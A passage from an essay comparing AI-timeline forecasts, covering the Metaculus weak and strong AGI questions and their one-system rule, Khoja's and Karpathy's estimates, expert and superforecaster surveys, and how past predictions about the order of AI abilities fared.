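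If it holds up, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median date, and before any robot could be trusted to wire a house. Robots still struggle in an ordinary kitchen. Respondents had expected both tasks to come late, but AI seems to have done one within two years of the last survey.

They probably made this mistake because they ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Very few people could solve a Millennium problem, while many can do an electrician's work. But a machine can check a formal proof automatically and practise on millions of problems, and neither is possible for pulling cable through an old wall. Erdil describes this misjudgment, in which people call a task easy because many people can do it.

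Some forecasts about mathematics were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and marks it false. His forecast may have been about nine months too early.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a record. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is an earlier version of its question about "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' harder question asks about the first "general AI system". Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, copies the harder question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The medians in the table are from the copy of Metaculus' question list for 26 October 2026.

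| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
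| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
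| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

A system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever ability comes last. The two medians are three years apart, presumably because forecasters expect the model car or the hostile two-hour conversation to come well after a video game. The exam and programming tests probably don't explain the gap, since models already do well on tests of that kind.

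The first range began a month before the date of the copy. Metaculus dates a success from when a company first described the system, even if the judges decide later. Forecasters were therefore giving about a one in four chance that a qualifying system had already been announced.

The easier question requires a system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the public internet has very probably been trained on more than that, so the rule, strictly applied, would disqualify it however good it was at mathematics.

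### Four specialists and a switchboard

Both questions test integration in the sense that they require "a single unified software system" to cover all the tasks. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects it sees while playing the game. Metaculus adds that the system must not be cobbled together from sub-systems that are each specialised for one test.

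Suppose a developer builds four programs for the easier question. One chats, one solves pronoun puzzles, one reads exam pages and does the mathematics, and one plays the game by sending joystick moves. A fifth program sends each input to the right one. Together they pass every test. But if a judge asks which room the player is in, none of them can answer, because the program that plays can't use language and the program that chats has never received input from the game.

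The developer could add a narrator that describes the screen. That would supply the reports Metaculus requires, but the narrator's account of the player's reasons would only be a guess. The judge could expose this by typing information the player needs, such as that the rope in the next room is a trap. A unified system will avoid the rope, while the player in the collection will grab it as before.

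Real products are harder to classify. A language model can call a calculator or write a program to play the game for it, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is one system with a tool or two systems. If the resolution of the easier Metaculus question is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Either question can also resolve on a confident, credible statement from a developer, without a demonstration, so the official date may depend partly on whether a company chooses to make the claim.

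The one-system rule probably delays the date less than people expected when Metaculus opened the questions in 2020, because one model can now hold a conversation, read a photographed page and explore a new game. Still, one trader in Manifold's 2025 market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against success because of this rule and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

AI Impacts has no such rule. Having a separate expert machine for every task would meet its definition of high-level machine intelligence, but none of those machines would meet Metaculus's criteria.

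### Khoja, Karpathy and the expert panel

Adam Khoja, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' list, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In the article where he gives these odds, he and Hiscott contrast them with Karpathy's estimate that AGI is around a decade away. Both forecasts date from October 2025, and neither Khoja nor Karpathy seems to have published a new one.

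The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, said 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

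| Forecast | Central date | What the system has to do | Physical work | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Pass four tests | No | Not tested |
| Khoja | End of 2028 | Score above 95% on ten components | No | Tested directly |
| First general AI | November 2030 | Pass four tests | Yes | Not tested |
| Karpathy | About 2035 | Be AGI, with no test attached | Not stated | One of the gaps he names |
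| Every task (AI researchers) | 2042 | Do all tasks better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Where a task needs it |
| Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | Beat 90th-percentile specialists on 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | No | Where the work needs it |

The panel's definition in the table is the version that the blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives.

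Khoja's forecast depends heavily on memory. A system with full marks elsewhere and none for memory storage would score 90%, so it needs more than five of the ten storage points to pass 95%. A 50% chance of passing 95% by 2028 therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will earn those points by then. A model could earn them through recall alone, because only two of the ten points are for applying what it has learned.

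Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any office job as well as a person does. This is a much harder version of the same ability, so he and Khoja could both be right. Neither Metaculus question tests for this ability, because a system that forgot everything overnight could still pass each test the next day.

### How much of the disagreement is about words

Researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive, which suggests that definitions don't cause most of the disagreement. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected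 one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five. About 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough.

People who share a definition still disagree a lot, though the sample is small. The phrase "a wide range" is also vague enough that two people could agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it qualifies.

A measured target avoids that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with 80% success on METR's measure. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These answers span nine years, even though the groups almost certainly understood the question the same way.

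The date moves further when the same people answer a different question. The experts who expect eight-hour software tasks in 2030 don't expect AGI until 2050. Their date for the software tasks is close to Khoja's date for his 95% score, so they probably roughly agree with him about progress on tasks with checkable answers. They seem to think something else in professional work will take another 20 years. The survey's figures don't show what that is, but good judgment in open-ended work is an obvious candidate.

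Most of the 22-year gap between Khoja's forecast and the panel's therefore probably comes from how they define AGI. But people's definitions also reflect which ability they expect to come last. Someone who thinks judgment is the hard part will want AGI to include top professionals' work, while someone who thinks memory is the hard part will accept a list of tested abilities that includes memory. Khoja and Karpathy seem to disagree more about the facts. Both name continual learning as an obstacle, but Khoja expects one breakthrough and ordinary engineering to be enough, while Karpathy sees several problems that will take years to solve.

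Forecasters also change their minds when the question stays the same. The median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. By 2023, when The Decoder reported these figures, it had fallen to January 2026. That month passed without any system meeting the question's criteria. The median for the harder question was April 2030 in a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), June 2033 that October, and November 2030 a year later. Because this median moved three years in eight months, it is weak evidence about a rival forecast that differs from it by five years.

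### What past mistakes about the order imply

The mathematics forecasts are a good reason to distrust any claim that an ability will come last because people find it difficult. A score of zero is not much better evidence that an ability will come last. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored zero on four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components, but GPT-5 scored zero on only one of those four, memory storage. The case that continual learning will come last has to rest on why it is hard to update a model's weights without damaging them, and that argument still stands.

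Moving every forecast earlier would also be a mistake, because some were already too early. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its pace, superforecasters most of all. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Moravec's forecast of general-purpose robots by 2010, however, was much too early.

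The forecasters in a survey about 2025 did better. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says they were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. The forecasters had volunteered, and half of them expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their success suggests that people who follow AI closely can predict next year's scores, but it doesn't show that they can predict progress in abilities that have no good measure, such as understanding a colleague or learning a job over several months.

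AI may not match human abilities in any clear order, at least for written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text tasks from real occupations. They found that AI was improving broadly across tasks instead of mastering one narrow group after another. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect 88% to 97% success on most text tasks by 2030.

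On that account, the last text tasks that AI matches humans on might share no special ability and just demand the highest quality. But the study counts work of "minimally sufficient quality", and it leaves out tasks that a language model can't attempt, so robots and lasting memory could lag far behind without affecting its results.

Many forecasts don't give an order in which AI will match human abilities, so they can't be wrong about it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his predictions each year, but this one gives him no conditions to check. Of his ten previous predictions, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet them all.

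A forecast about the order in which AI will match human abilities could be easy to grade if it named two abilities and a test for each. For example, someone could bet that an AI system will learn an unfamiliar office job over a month as well as a typical new employee before a robot can wire an ordinary house to the standard of a qualified electrician. The bet would resolve as soon as either happened, so nobody would have to wait for AI to match the last ability.
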